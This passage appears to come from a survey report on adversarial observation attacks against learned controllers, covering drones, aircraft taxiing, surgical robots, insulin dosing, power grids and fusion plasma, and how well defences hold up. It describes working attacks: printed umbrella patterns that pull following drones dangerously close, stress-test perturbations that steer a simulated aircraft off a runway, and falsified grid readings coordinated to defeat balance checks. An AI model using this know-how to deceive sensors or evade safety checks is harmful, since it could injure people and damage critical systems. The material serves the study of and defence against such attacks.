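3. If *Aᵢ* is close enough to *Aᵢⱼ* for every *j*, the robot carries out *Aᵢ*. Otherwise, the system tries the next first mask.

One of the second masks must hide the whole patch. With that mask in place, the model receives the same image as it would without an attack, so the attack doesn't affect its output. Any *Aᵢ* that passes the test is close to this output.

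"Close enough" has to allow for the harmless changes that masks cause. The method measures the typical difference *Qᵢⱼ* for each pair of masks on unattacked runs, and accepts a difference *d* if

*d*(*Aᵢⱼ*, *Aᵢ*) ≤ τ*Qᵢⱼ*

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two masks typically change the movements by 2% of their range and τ is 2, the limit is 4%. The group sets τ using a separate set of unattacked runs. For each run, they find the smallest τ that would let every decision pass. With 99 such runs and a permitted rejection rate of 5%, they would take the 95th smallest value. A new unattacked run of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of failing the test.

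Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the method works against patches in simulation and on a real robot, and against textures in simulation. It guarantees only that the robot's movements are close to those the model would have chosen from a masked but unattacked image, and that choice may be wrong. It guarantees success at the task only if the robot would also have succeeded under every relevant combination of masks. The guarantee does not cover a patch that looks larger than the permitted square, perhaps because the wrist camera has moved close to it.

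The calculations also take time. With nine masks, a single decision can require about 90 runs of the model, though it may need only ten or so if the first mask passes. If no mask passes, the arm still moves, using the candidate with the smallest disagreement found, and the system marks the action as uncertified. A designer could make the arm stop instead, but then anyone with a suitable patch could halt the robot.

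## Which aircraft, medical and industrial systems are exposed?

Consumer drones that follow a person are the clearest case, because researchers have made real ones fly too close to their subjects. In simulation, altered readings have also pushed a taxiing aircraft off a runway and made learned power-grid controllers fail. The exposure described below for racing drones, fighter jets, surgical robots, insulin dosing and fusion experiments is inferred from how those systems work, not from demonstrated attacks.

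### Drones that follow a person

Many camera drones can follow someone and film from a constant distance. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. A neural network uses a reference picture of the person to find them in each new frame and draws a box around them. A conventional controller then turns the drone to keep the box in the middle of the frame, and moves it forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. The controller, not the network, chooses the drone's movements, but its only measure of distance is the size of the box.

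In the attack, the person opens an umbrella with a printed pattern and points it at the drone. The network draws its box around a small part of the umbrella, and the controller responds as if the person had moved away. An object's width in a picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so if the box shrinks to a fraction *r* of its correct width, the drone stops at

new distance = *r* × original distance

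A box half the correct width brings a drone from 12 metres away to 6. To bring it within half a metre, the box must be about 1/24 of the correct width. The group therefore also designed patterns that make the box keep shrinking as the drone approaches.

The attack was tested on three commercial drones in flight, ten times each, without access to their software. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres in six flights, close enough for a net to catch it, and within 6 metres in three, but never within half a metre. Two lighter models, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, normally follow at about 2 metres. The Neo came within half a metre in six flights and the X1 in eight, close enough to crash or for the person to hit them. Ten flights give only a rough estimate, since six successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. Only one of the umbrellas worked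 on these drones.

The group reports success rates of up to 100% against its own drone, whose tracking network it knew. An experimenter carried the drone forward, rather than flying it, until the box returned to its original size. The starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some runs began within the 9-metre limit. The half-metre limit is more informative. Both patterns designed to keep shrinking the box met that limit every time, and the other four never did.

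Xie and colleagues suspect that the DJI Mini 4 Pro has a check on its tracking that the lighter drones lack. Such checks can fail. In tests on recorded video, PercepGuard, a published detector, raised an alarm for 61% of ordinary attacks but only 3% of attacks designed to evade it.

The attacker in this case is the person closest to the drone, and may have a good reason to carry out the attack. US police departments use drones that follow people, but a stalker might use one too, and the researchers point out that a victim could use the umbrella in self-defence. The researchers informed the manufacturers before publishing.

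### Racing drones

A racing drone's network has more direct control. *Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone whose policy outputs the total thrust and three rotation rates. The drone flew at up to 40 km/h and completed all six test runs through a course of gates.

The camera picture passes through two networks. The first detects the inner edges of the gates, and software shrinks its output to an 84 by 84 grid of numbers, each giving the detector's confidence that a gate edge is there. The second network, the policy, receives these 7,056 numbers and its own last three actions. The Atari experiments inspired this simplified picture, which has the same resolution as their frames. It also made training practical, because a simulator can draw gate edges in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

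Geles and colleagues did not report an attack, so the weak points have to be inferred. The grid leaves out the background and lighting, so an attacker working through the camera would have to mislead the detector. If the detector mistook a pattern for a gate edge, the policy would receive it as a strong, clear signal. In training, the group drew 10% of the edge segments in random places, which prepares the policy for ordinary detection errors but not for errors an attacker chooses. The success rate also fell drastically when no gate was in view for several frames, so briefly hiding the gates might be enough to make the policy fail.

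The radio link is another possible target. The drone sends its video to a computer on the ground, which runs both networks and sends commands back. At top speed, the drone covers 37 centimetres in the 33 milliseconds each picture takes to arrive, so a person could hardly intervene before a crash.

Drones flown by learned policies can already beat human champions at racing. One from Delft University of Technology did so in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. An earlier system had beaten human world champions but crashed in 40% of its races against people. Races take place on closed courses, where a crash is likely to destroy only the drone. Geles and colleagues suggest using similar designs to inspect ships and power lines, with manholes or pylons as landmarks instead of gates. A crash there could damage equipment or injure a worker.

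### Fighter jets with learned pilots

The US Air Force is testing learned policies to fly the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Edwards Air Force Base reports that some were dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other.

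These early agents did not depend on a sensor pointed at the opponent. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors and that the teams received a fixed observation for their agents. In April 2026, however, an infrared sensor on the aircraft tracked a live training jet and passed target data to an AI agent, which flew the X-62A into position to intercept it. The agent carried out 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). In July 2026, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced that an AI agent was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit (DARPA, 2026).

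With a live infrared sensor, an opponent could try to deceive the sensor from outside the aircraft, as decoy flares do with heat-seeking missiles. When the target data was simulated, an attacker would have needed access to the aircraft's computers or data links. This risk is also an inference, because no public test of such an attack on these agents is known. The sensor's own software tracks the target, and the agent apparently receives the resulting target data rather than the raw image, so a faint pixel pattern would have to survive that processing to affect the agent.

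Several layers of protection surround the agents:

- Safety pilots on board the X-62A can disengage the AI independently. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, they never had to during the dogfights.
- The aircraft keeps experiments within a reduced range of flight conditions, which gives the safety pilot room to recover, as *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) explains.
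- A safety filter can blend the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within set limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that one passed all 14 of its test points on the X-62A in September 2024, including deliberate attempts to break the limits. A human was flying in those tests, so they do not show how the filter would work with a learned pilot.

The agents' dogfight record is encouraging for normal operation, but nobody was trying to deceive them. A filter that limits the aircraft's motion would also not prevent a smooth turn towards the wrong target if the turn stayed within those limits. Future aircraft will have less protection, because DARPA plans for human pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft, which will have no safety pilot on board.

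### TaxiNet under stress testing

TaxiNet is a Boeing research system for keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera on the right wing, and a hand-coded controller turns these estimates into a steering angle. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

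Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained their own small version for a light aircraft in a flight simulator. They cropped each image and reduced it to 8 by 16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers. The steering rule was linear, so they merged it into the network's last layer to get a single network that maps an image to a rudder command.

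It worked well without disturbances. The group ran 400 simulations with random starting positions and four kinds of cloud cover. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline and never more than about a metre away.

*Adaptive stress testing* then looked for the likeliest way to make it fail. If *aᵢ* is the disturbance added to frame *i*, the search maximises

*p*(*a*₀) × *p*(*a*₁) × … × *p*(*aₜ*₋₁), provided that the aircraft ends up off the runway

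Small disturbances count as more likely than large ones. Searching over 128 pixel values at every step would have taken far too long, so the researchers used a verification tool called Marabou, which can determine whether any change within ε alters the rudder command by at least a given amount. Repeating this check with different amounts leads to the most harmful change, which FGSM only approximates. The search then covered only one value per frame, which set how hard to push the rudder and in which direction.

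The search found no failure with an ε of 0.027 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. At 0.028, it found a failure in which the aircraft went more than 10 metres from the centreline, and off the runway, in 26 one-second steps. At 0.040, the failure took 11 steps.

The successful sequences also depended on timing. At a strength of 0.040, pushing left in every frame was enough. At 0.035, the controller could resist a constant push, so the search first sent the aircraft to the right and then sharply back to the left. With more strengths available, the search made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centreline until it left the runway. Testing single images would not have found these failures.

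Random noise had much less effect. Even when the group drew 5,000 random disturbances for each frame, with an ε of 0.035, and used the most effective one, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres. By the linear argument, an aligned change to 128 inputs is at most √128, or about 11, times as effective as a typical random one. By the same argument, an ε of about 0.015 should have the same effect here as 0.001 has on an Atari input. The measured threshold of 0.028 is of that order, although leaving a runway is hard to compare with losing a game.

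The disturbances darkened the lines at the runway's edges and had the most effect when the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When the group replayed the same attack from other starting points, aircraft that crossed at a gap left the runway, while those that crossed at a dash stayed on it. Worn edge paint might therefore cause trouble without any attacker, though the group did not test that.

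The 10-metre criterion is lenient, and noise too weak to cause an accident can still make a controller miss its specification. At an ε of 0.02 the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline, which passes this test but could still break Boeing's 1.5-metre rule. *SAVER* (2024) tested TaxiNet against a stricter criterion, starting the aircraft 5 metres off centre and adding random noise to every pixel. After 100 metres of taxiing, the controller could not bring the aircraft within a metre of the centreline with 90% reliability.

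### What verification proved about TaxiNet

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, set out to prove that the aircraft would stay on the runway. They used a simple model of its motion, where *p* is the distance from the centreline, θ the heading error, φ the steering angle, *v* the speed and *L* the distance between the front and back wheels:

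φ = −0.74*p* − 0.44θ

*p* ← *p* + *v*Δ*t* sin θ

θ ← θ + (*v*/*L*)Δ*t* tan φ

If the aircraft is 5 metres off centre and points straight ahead, the steering angle is −3.7°. At 5 metres per second, with wheels 5 metres apart, the aircraft then turns back at nearly 4° per second.

The state consists of only two numbers, *p* and θ, which existing methods can handle. The image has 128, and nobody can write down which combinations of 128 pixels look like a runway. The group got around this in four steps:

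1. They trained a generator, a network that produces a realistic runway image from the two state numbers and two further numbers. The further numbers cover other variations, such as where the painted dashes appear.
2. They joined the generator to the controller, which gave a combined network with four inputs instead of 128.
3. They divided the possible states into 16,384 cells and calculated, for each cell, the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image could cause.
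4. From these angles they worked out every cell that the aircraft could reach next, and repeated the calculation.

The calculation is conservative, so any cell it marks as safe is safe within the model, but a cell it doesn't mark as safe may be safe too. It showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error starts below 10°, the aircraft settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

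The proof and the stress test can both be correct because they cover different images. The guarantee applies only to images that the generator can produce, and Katz and colleagues left added noise to future work. An attacker's image can be very close to a generated one and still fall outside the guarantee. For example, changing all 128 pixels by 0.028 gives a perturbation with an ℓ₂ size of 0.028 × √128 ≈ 0.32, less than a third of the change from turning a single pixel from black to white. The proof is valuable for ordinary conditions on the stretch of runway that supplied the training images, but it gives no guarantee against an observation attack.

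These TaxiNet studies took place in simulation. On a real aircraft moving at 5 metres per second, a pilot would usually have time to brake. Julian and colleagues suggest studying whether a second camera on the left wing would help.

### Surgical robots

The surgical robot SRT-H operates from camera images. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it by imitation and tested it on pig gallbladders outside the body. In the tests, it placed clips and made cuts without a surgeon at the controls. One of its two networks chooses the next step and expresses it as a verbal instruction, and the other turns the instruction and the images into movements.

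Researchers are also studying learned robot assistance for surgeons. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluated general-purpose robot policies on suture following, in which the robot assists a surgeon who is sewing, and concluded that such assistance is feasible. It also cites RoboNurse-VLA, a robotic scrub nurse based on a vision-language-action model. Adversarial patches have defeated several vision-language-action models in other settings.

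The claim that SRT-H is exposed is an inference from this similarity. A stranger could hardly place a printed patch in an operating theatre, so a more realistic attacker seems to be someone who breaks into the hospital's network and alters the video. SRT-H's first network can issue corrections when something goes wrong, but it also depends on camera images, so false images could mislead both networks at once. The main protection is that SRT-H has not been used on a patient. If it were, a supervising surgeon would have to notice the error before the robot made an irreversible cut.

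### Insulin dosing

A learned insulin controller needs few inputs, mainly recent glucose readings, doses and meals. Researchers have mostly tried reinforcement learning for insulin dosing on simulated patients, while the pumps people wear generally use conventional algorithms.

A simple dosing rule shows where the danger lies:

dose = (glucose reading − target) / fall in glucose per unit of insulin

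As an illustration, suppose the target is 6 millimoles per litre and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 3. At a true level of 7, the rule gives 0.33 units. If an attacker raises the reading to 10, the rule gives 1.33 units, and the true level falls by 4 to a dangerously low 3. The false reading looks ordinary, as an overstated gap to the car in front does, and even a faultless policy would act on it.

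Small inputs make some defences easier, however. Glucose changes slowly, so software can flag a sudden jump, although an attacker could evade this check by raising the readings gradually. A fixed limit on the dose works whatever the policy outputs. The body's slow response also leaves time for an alarm and a finger-prick test, but nobody can remove insulin the pump has already delivered.

### Power grids

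A grid controller may receive hundreds of voltage and power flow measurements. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) attacked learned controllers on two simulated tasks. One was to regulate voltage on a standard test grid. The other, from the Learning to Run a Power Network competition, was to reconfigure a grid to keep it running.

Changing the measurements by 5% overall moved the agents' actions far from normal and often pushed voltages and power flows outside the permitted limits. On the competition task, the attack cut the average reward by over 75% and made the grid fail much sooner. Random changes did less harm. Some actions were hard to influence, including the power output at two of the generators in the voltage task.

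The 5% is measured in the ℓ₂ norm, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few measurements. If a grid has 400 measurements of equal size *v*, their ℓ₂ norm is *v*√400 = 20*v*, and 5% of that is *v*. The attacker could shift every measurement by 5% or change a single one by 100%.

*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) attacked agents that had won or placed highly in the 2020 competitions by disconnecting power lines. This is an attack on the environment rather than on the observations, and an agent that copes well with a lost line may still fail when someone falsifies its readings.

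An attacker might also target the consumers' side of the power grid. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) links observation attacks to load-altering attacks, which disturb a grid by changing how much electricity its users draw. Learned controllers in buildings could be easier to reach than a control room, and many of them switching together could affect the whole grid.

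These agents ran simulated grids. In a real grid, human operators and automatic protection equipment could stop a bad command before it caused damage. Checking that the power entering a substation equals the power leaving it can also expose false readings. If 100 megawatts flow in and two lines carry away 60 and 40, falsely reporting the 60 as 50 leaves 10 megawatts unaccounted for. An attacker who also reports the 40 as 50 restores the balance, so the check makes the attacker control more sensors but does not rule out an attack.

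### Fusion plasma

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, used a deep policy on a real fusion device, the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, an extremely hot gas. The policy received 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and set the voltages of 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. It ran in experiments, not in a power plant.

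With 92 inputs, an aligned perturbation is at most 9.6 times as effective as a random one, so by this argument the policy is closer to TaxiNet than to an Atari network. The readings all measure the same magnetic field, so they constrain one another, which makes crude tampering easier to detect. But this also means that untampered data never vary in some directions of the input space, and Haldar and colleagues showed for simpler networks that such directions can be a weakness.

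Any attack on this policy remains hypothetical. The attacker would need access to the instruments or the control computer of a closed research facility. Each step lasts a tenth of a millisecond, so no operator could react in time, and only automatic protection could prevent harm. Loss of control would most likely end the experiment and might damage the machine. Injury is much less likely if people stay out of the hall while the machine runs.

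### The domains compared

The table covers only the systems described above. "Inferred" means that the exposure follows from the design and that no demonstrated attack supports it.

| System | Use | What the network observes | Observation attack | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-following drone | On sale; a conventional controller flies it | Camera images | Shown on three commercial models | Tracking checks on some models |
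| Racing drone | Races and research | Camera images, reduced to gate edges in one design | Inferred | Closed course |
| X-62A and converted F-16s | Flight tests | Target data, since 2026 from a live sensor | Inferred | Pilots on board, flight limits |
| TaxiNet | Research | Camera image, reduced to 128 numbers | Shown in simulation | Low speed, a pilot's brakes |
| SRT-H | Laboratory, on animal tissue | Camera images | Inferred | No patient involved |
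| Learned insulin dosing | Mostly simulated patients | A few readings | Inferred | Dose limits, alarms |
| Learned grid control | Simulated grids | Many electrical measurements | Shown in simulation | Operators, protection equipment |
| Plasma control | Experiments on a real tokamak | 92 measurements | Inferred | Closed site, automatic shutdown |

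## How well do the defences work?

Special training can make a policy far more resistant to small perturbations, and for a few simple tasks a calculation can prove that no perturbation below a given size changes any action. But stronger attacks have repeatedly lowered the scores of policies that had looked robust, and guarantees against small pixel changes do not extend to a large patch. Checks outside the policy can catch some of the attacks that training doesn't stop, if they don't rely on the same false observations.

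### Why training on attacks disappointed

The obvious defence is *adversarial training*, which means attacking the policy while it learns. It had already helped image classifiers, including the digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues.

In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) tested adversarial training on DQN policies for Pong and Breakout. Once a policy was close to its best score, they began altering its frames with FGSM while it kept learning. They altered each frame with a fixed probability and changed no pixel by more than 0.004, about one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

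When Behzadan and Munir altered 20% or 40% of the frames, the score fell for a while and then recovered. At 80% or 100%, it did not recover during the experiment. DQN learns from random samples of stored experience, and they suggest that a policy adapts only once enough of that experience comes from altered frames. The recovered policies played almost as well as before on unaltered frames, and better than ordinary policies when FGSM altered every frame.

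According to Zhang and colleagues (2020), this training raised the Pong policy's score under attack from −21 to −5. A Pong score is the difference in points, from −21 to +21, so the policy still lost by roughly 21–16. They then repeated the training, altering half of the frames, and tested the policy with a ten-step search instead of FGSM's single step. The policy lost every point. The perturbations were about the same size as Behzadan and Munir's, so the better search is a likely reason, though the training runs also differed. Kos and Song had warned of this risk. The retrained policy also played worse on unaltered frames, averaging 10.1 instead of 21.

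The results on simulated robots were even worse. With attacks on half of the training steps, Hopper's normal return was 174 instead of 3,168, and Walker2d's was −11 instead of 4,620.

The closed loop explains much of the difference from classifiers. A classifier that mislabels a training image is still given the correct label and then another image. A policy under strong attack may fail early in every run, never reach the states where it could earn reward, and so have little to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. A policy can recover from badly corrupted readings on open ground, but no amount of training will get it across the bridge if the attacker corrupts its readings there. Training with weak attacks avoids this problem, but the policy then learns to resist only weak attacks.

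### Penalising different actions for similar observations

Zhang and colleagues (2020) took another approach. The policy gathers experience from honest observations, and training adds a penalty if its action would change under a small perturbation:

training loss = usual loss + κ × penalty

The weight κ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty follows from SA-MDP theory, in which an attack can reduce return only slightly if it barely changes the policy's action probabilities.

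For a DQN policy, the penalty for an observation *s* is

max{ max over *ŝ* in *B*(*s*) and *a* ≠ *a** of [*Q*(*ŝ*, *a*) − *Q*(*ŝ*, *a**)], −*c* }

Here *a** is the action with the highest Q-value on the honest observation, and *c* is a small positive constant. Suppose "up" has a Q-value of 2.0 on an honest Pong frame and "down" has 1.6. If the worst permitted perturbation changes these to 1.7 and 1.9, "down" leads by 0.2 and the penalty is 0.2. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce that lead. Once "up" stays ahead by at least *c* under every permitted perturbation, the penalty is −*c* and no longer affects the weights.

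A robot's movements vary continuously rather than switching between separate actions, so the penalty is based on the largest distance between the policy's action for the true observation and its action for any nearby observation.

Finding the worst neighbour is itself an attack. A gradient search may miss the worst case. *Convex relaxation* instead calculates a range that is certain to contain every possible output. The simplest version uses intervals. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂) and both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Its output must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for each Q-value. The ranges are usually too wide, because the calculation allows combinations of values that no real input can produce.

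The table gives average scores without and with the ten-step attack, at an ε of 1/255.

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21 / −21 | 34 / 0 | 1,308 / 56 |
| Attacks on half the frames | 10.1 / −21 | 25.4 / 0 | 1,126 / 9 |
| Penalty, gradient search | 21 / 21 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 |
| Penalty, convex relaxation | 21 / 21 | 30 / 30 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

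Increasing the search to 50 steps did no further harm to the policies in the last row. The improvement is large, but an ε of 1/255 is the smallest change an 8-bit image can hold. The scores therefore measure resistance to very faint patterns, not to visible changes. Korkmaz found that such policies were still sensitive to gradual changes across the image.

The penalty also helped simulated robots. Under attack, the pendulum policy's score had fallen from 1,000 to 92, but it stayed at 1,000 when Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with convex relaxation. On Humanoid, a simulated body with 376 inputs, the strongest of five attacks cut an ordinary policy's score from 5,271 to 884, while the score of the best policy trained with the penalty fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. On Hopper, though, even the best policy trained with the penalty dropped from 3,523 to 1,403.

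### Training against a learned adversary

The penalty makes a policy respond more smoothly to its observations, but it doesn't teach the policy how to act when those observations may be false. The policy that repeatedly ran into a trap in the grid task was a lookup table, so it had no neural network to smooth.

In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained the policy and an adversarial network together, in a method called *alternating training with learned adversaries* (ATLA). The method first trains the adversary to lower the return of a fixed policy, then trains the policy to earn reward against that fixed adversary, and repeats these two steps. They also gave some policies memory with an LSTM, a type of network that carries information forward from earlier steps.

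The table gives the normal return, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack. Each entry is for the agent with median robustness out of 21.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Penalty only | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| Memory only | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
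| Memory and learned adversary | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| Memory, learned adversary and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Memory helped little unless the policy was also trained against an adversary. Combining memory, adversarial training and the penalty gave the most robust policy on every robot, although Hopper still lost nearly half its return under attack. On Ant, which has 111 inputs, adding the penalty made the biggest difference. On Hopper, a stronger penalty alone did not match ATLA, and at the highest weight tested, the return without an attack fell to 1,436.

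The strongest test attack was a learned adversary, the same kind of opponent that ATLA policies had trained against. The results are therefore less informative about attacks that work differently.

### What stronger attacks did to robust policies

Later research tested the same methods with newer attacks. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained 17 agents with each of several methods and reported median results under six attacks, including the learned adversary and PA-AD. One method, RADIAL, builds its penalty from guaranteed ranges for the network's outputs, calculated with intervals as in the example above. Another, WocaR, estimates the worst return the policy could receive and trains the policy to raise it.

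| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Penalty of Zhang and colleagues | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |

As before, the second number is the return under the most harmful attack. All three methods did better than ordinary training in that case, but on the first three robots their policies still lost more than half their normal return.

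How robust a policy appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it. The Walker2d policy trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty scored 4,875 without an attack and 4,833 under an attack that changes each action as much as possible. Robust Sarsa reduced the score to 2,775, and PA-AD reduced it to 997. The score under any one attack is therefore an upper limit on the score under the strongest attack, and a new attack can lower that limit. Scores also varied a great deal from run to run, so small differences between the methods mean little.

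### The cost in normal performance

Li and colleagues also trained policies against the strongest adversary they could compute, to maximise the worst-case return. The normal return of these policies was lower than that of ordinarily trained policies by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant.

The proportion of return lost to an attack can make such policies look better than they are when their return is already low without an attack. The Ant policy trained this way lost only about 4% under its worst attack, from 1,709 to 1,648. The policy trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty lost more than half but still earned 2,355.

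Li and colleagues argue that a policy can be made robust to attack without performing worse when there is no attack. They consider an adversary limited to false readings that don't change which action is best. Against this adversary, the best policy without an attack is also the best under attack. Zhang and colleagues' three-state ring does not contradict this result, because the adversary in that example could make any state look like any other.

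That policy is hard to find. Training improves a policy through small steps and can stall wherever no small step helps. The strongest adversary sharply lowers the return of fragile policies, which creates more points where training can stall, often at policies that are robust but have low returns. In a simple example, training stalled at such a point from about a third of the starting policies.

The group's alternative, BARPO, uses a milder adversary that changes the policy's action probabilities as much as possible without aiming for the lowest return. Combined with ordinary training, it gave HalfCheetah a normal return of 4,837 and a worst-case return of 3,181. On Hopper, the worst-case return was still only 1,340.

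Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often attacks happen. If every attack on HalfCheetah is the worst of the six, the policy trained against the strongest adversary, with returns of 1,412 and 1,079, has a higher average return than the ordinary one only when attacks occur in more than about 74% of runs. For BARPO the threshold is about 6%. These figures measure reward, not injuries, so a designer who fears a dangerous failure might accept a much larger loss of normal performance.

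### Limiting the attacks used in training

The method in *Reward-Preserving Attacks* addresses the bridge problem by changing the attack's strength from state to state. Whatever the attacker does, a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to earn at least

worst return + α × (normal return − worst return)

If the return from some state is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, an α of 0.6 means that a return of at least 68 must remain achievable. A strong perturbation may satisfy this condition on open ground, but only a weak one will on the bridge. A separate network estimates how each strength would affect the return. Training mostly uses strengths within the limit and occasionally a stronger attack.

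The test of the reward-preserving method started from a trained HalfCheetah policy. Training it further at one fixed attack strength produced policies that resisted attacks near that strength, but not attacks that were much weaker or much stronger. Training at random strengths gave broader protection. The reward-preserving method, with α set to 0.6, did better than both, including when there was no attack.

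The evidence comes from one simulated robot with 17 inputs, with three training runs per setting. The main comparison also used a gradient attack that considers one step at a time rather than a learned adversary that plans ahead. The results support adapting attack strength during training but do not establish how well the policies would withstand the strongest attacks.

### Controllers trained with safety constraints

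*Safe reinforcement learning* trains a policy to behave safely rather than to resist attacks. The policy receives a reward for the task and a cost for unsafe events, such as entering a forbidden area. Training maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit *d*. A policy that learns to respect this limit when its observations are accurate may still exceed it when they are false.

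In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked safe reinforcement learning controllers without their weights and without querying them. The attacker needed recordings of safe operation and a simulator for the same task. From these it learned to predict the next observation, to score how far a situation departed from the safe recordings, and to imitate a controller for the task. It then searched for perturbations that pushed the imitation towards high-scoring situations, and used them on the real controller.

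The group tested the attack on five simulated driving and drone tasks, with three perturbation sizes each. In 12 of the 15 cases, it caused more unsafe behaviour than every other method with the same access. In seven of those 12, it also beat attacks that could use the target's own estimates of reward and cost. The group also ran the attack on a physical mobile robot. Recordings that a company publishes to help others train safe robots could therefore also help an attacker.

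Fan and colleagues then tested six hardened versions of the controllers. A penalty like the one Zhang and colleagues proposed reduced the harm. Adversarial training gave inconsistent protection, as did contaminating the recordings to mislead the attacker.

The total number of violations in a run can understate a serious failure if the run ends early. A controller that breaks a rule in 10% of 300 steps has 30 violations, while one that breaks it in half of its steps but crashes after 40 has only 20. Fan and colleagues therefore also report the rate of violations per step and how often runs end early. Task reward can't replace these measures, because earlier studies they cite found attacks that caused safety violations without lowering the reward.

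### What a certificate guarantees

Every result so far depends on the attacks that researchers happened to try. A certificate instead covers every perturbation up to a stated size.

Convex relaxation can certify that an attack won't change a policy's action. If the lowest possible Q-value of the chosen action is higher than the highest possible Q-value of every other action, no permitted perturbation can change the choice. Zhang and colleagues (2020) checked each action in their test runs at an ε of 1/255. For policies trained with convex relaxation, they could certify all the actions in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. For policies trained with the gradient search, they could certify none. The Pong policy trained this way had still won every point under attack, so a missing certificate doesn't prove that a policy is weak.

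In Pong, the guarantee also covers the score in the tested runs, because the policy takes the same actions with or without the attack. In BankHeist, about 16 actions in every 1,000 have no guarantee. If an attacker changes one of them, the game may reach frames that nobody has checked, and the guarantee no longer limits how far the score can fall.

#### Adding noise on purpose

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2022) certifies the total return directly. The system adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation, after any tampering and before the policy receives it. A perturbation much smaller than σ is hard to distinguish from the noise, so it can only slightly change how often a run achieves a high return.

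Let *p* be the probability that the policy reaches a certain score without an attack, with the noise switched on. Under attack, that probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *B*/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. *B* is the attacker's budget for the whole run, calculated by squaring the ℓ₂ sizes of all the perturbations, adding them up and taking the square root. The guarantee holds even if the attacker adapts to what has happened so far.

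Suppose a game policy reaches its target score in 99% of noisy runs, and both σ and *B* are 0.2. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, subtracting *B*/σ = 1 leaves 1.33, and Φ(1.33) is about 0.91. The policy is therefore guaranteed to reach the score in at least about 91% of runs, whatever the attacker does within the budget.

That budget is small. On a single 84-by-84-pixel frame, it allows a change of 0.2/84, or about 0.0024, to every pixel, which is less than one 8-bit brightness step. If the attacker uses all of it on one frame, none remains for the rest of the run.

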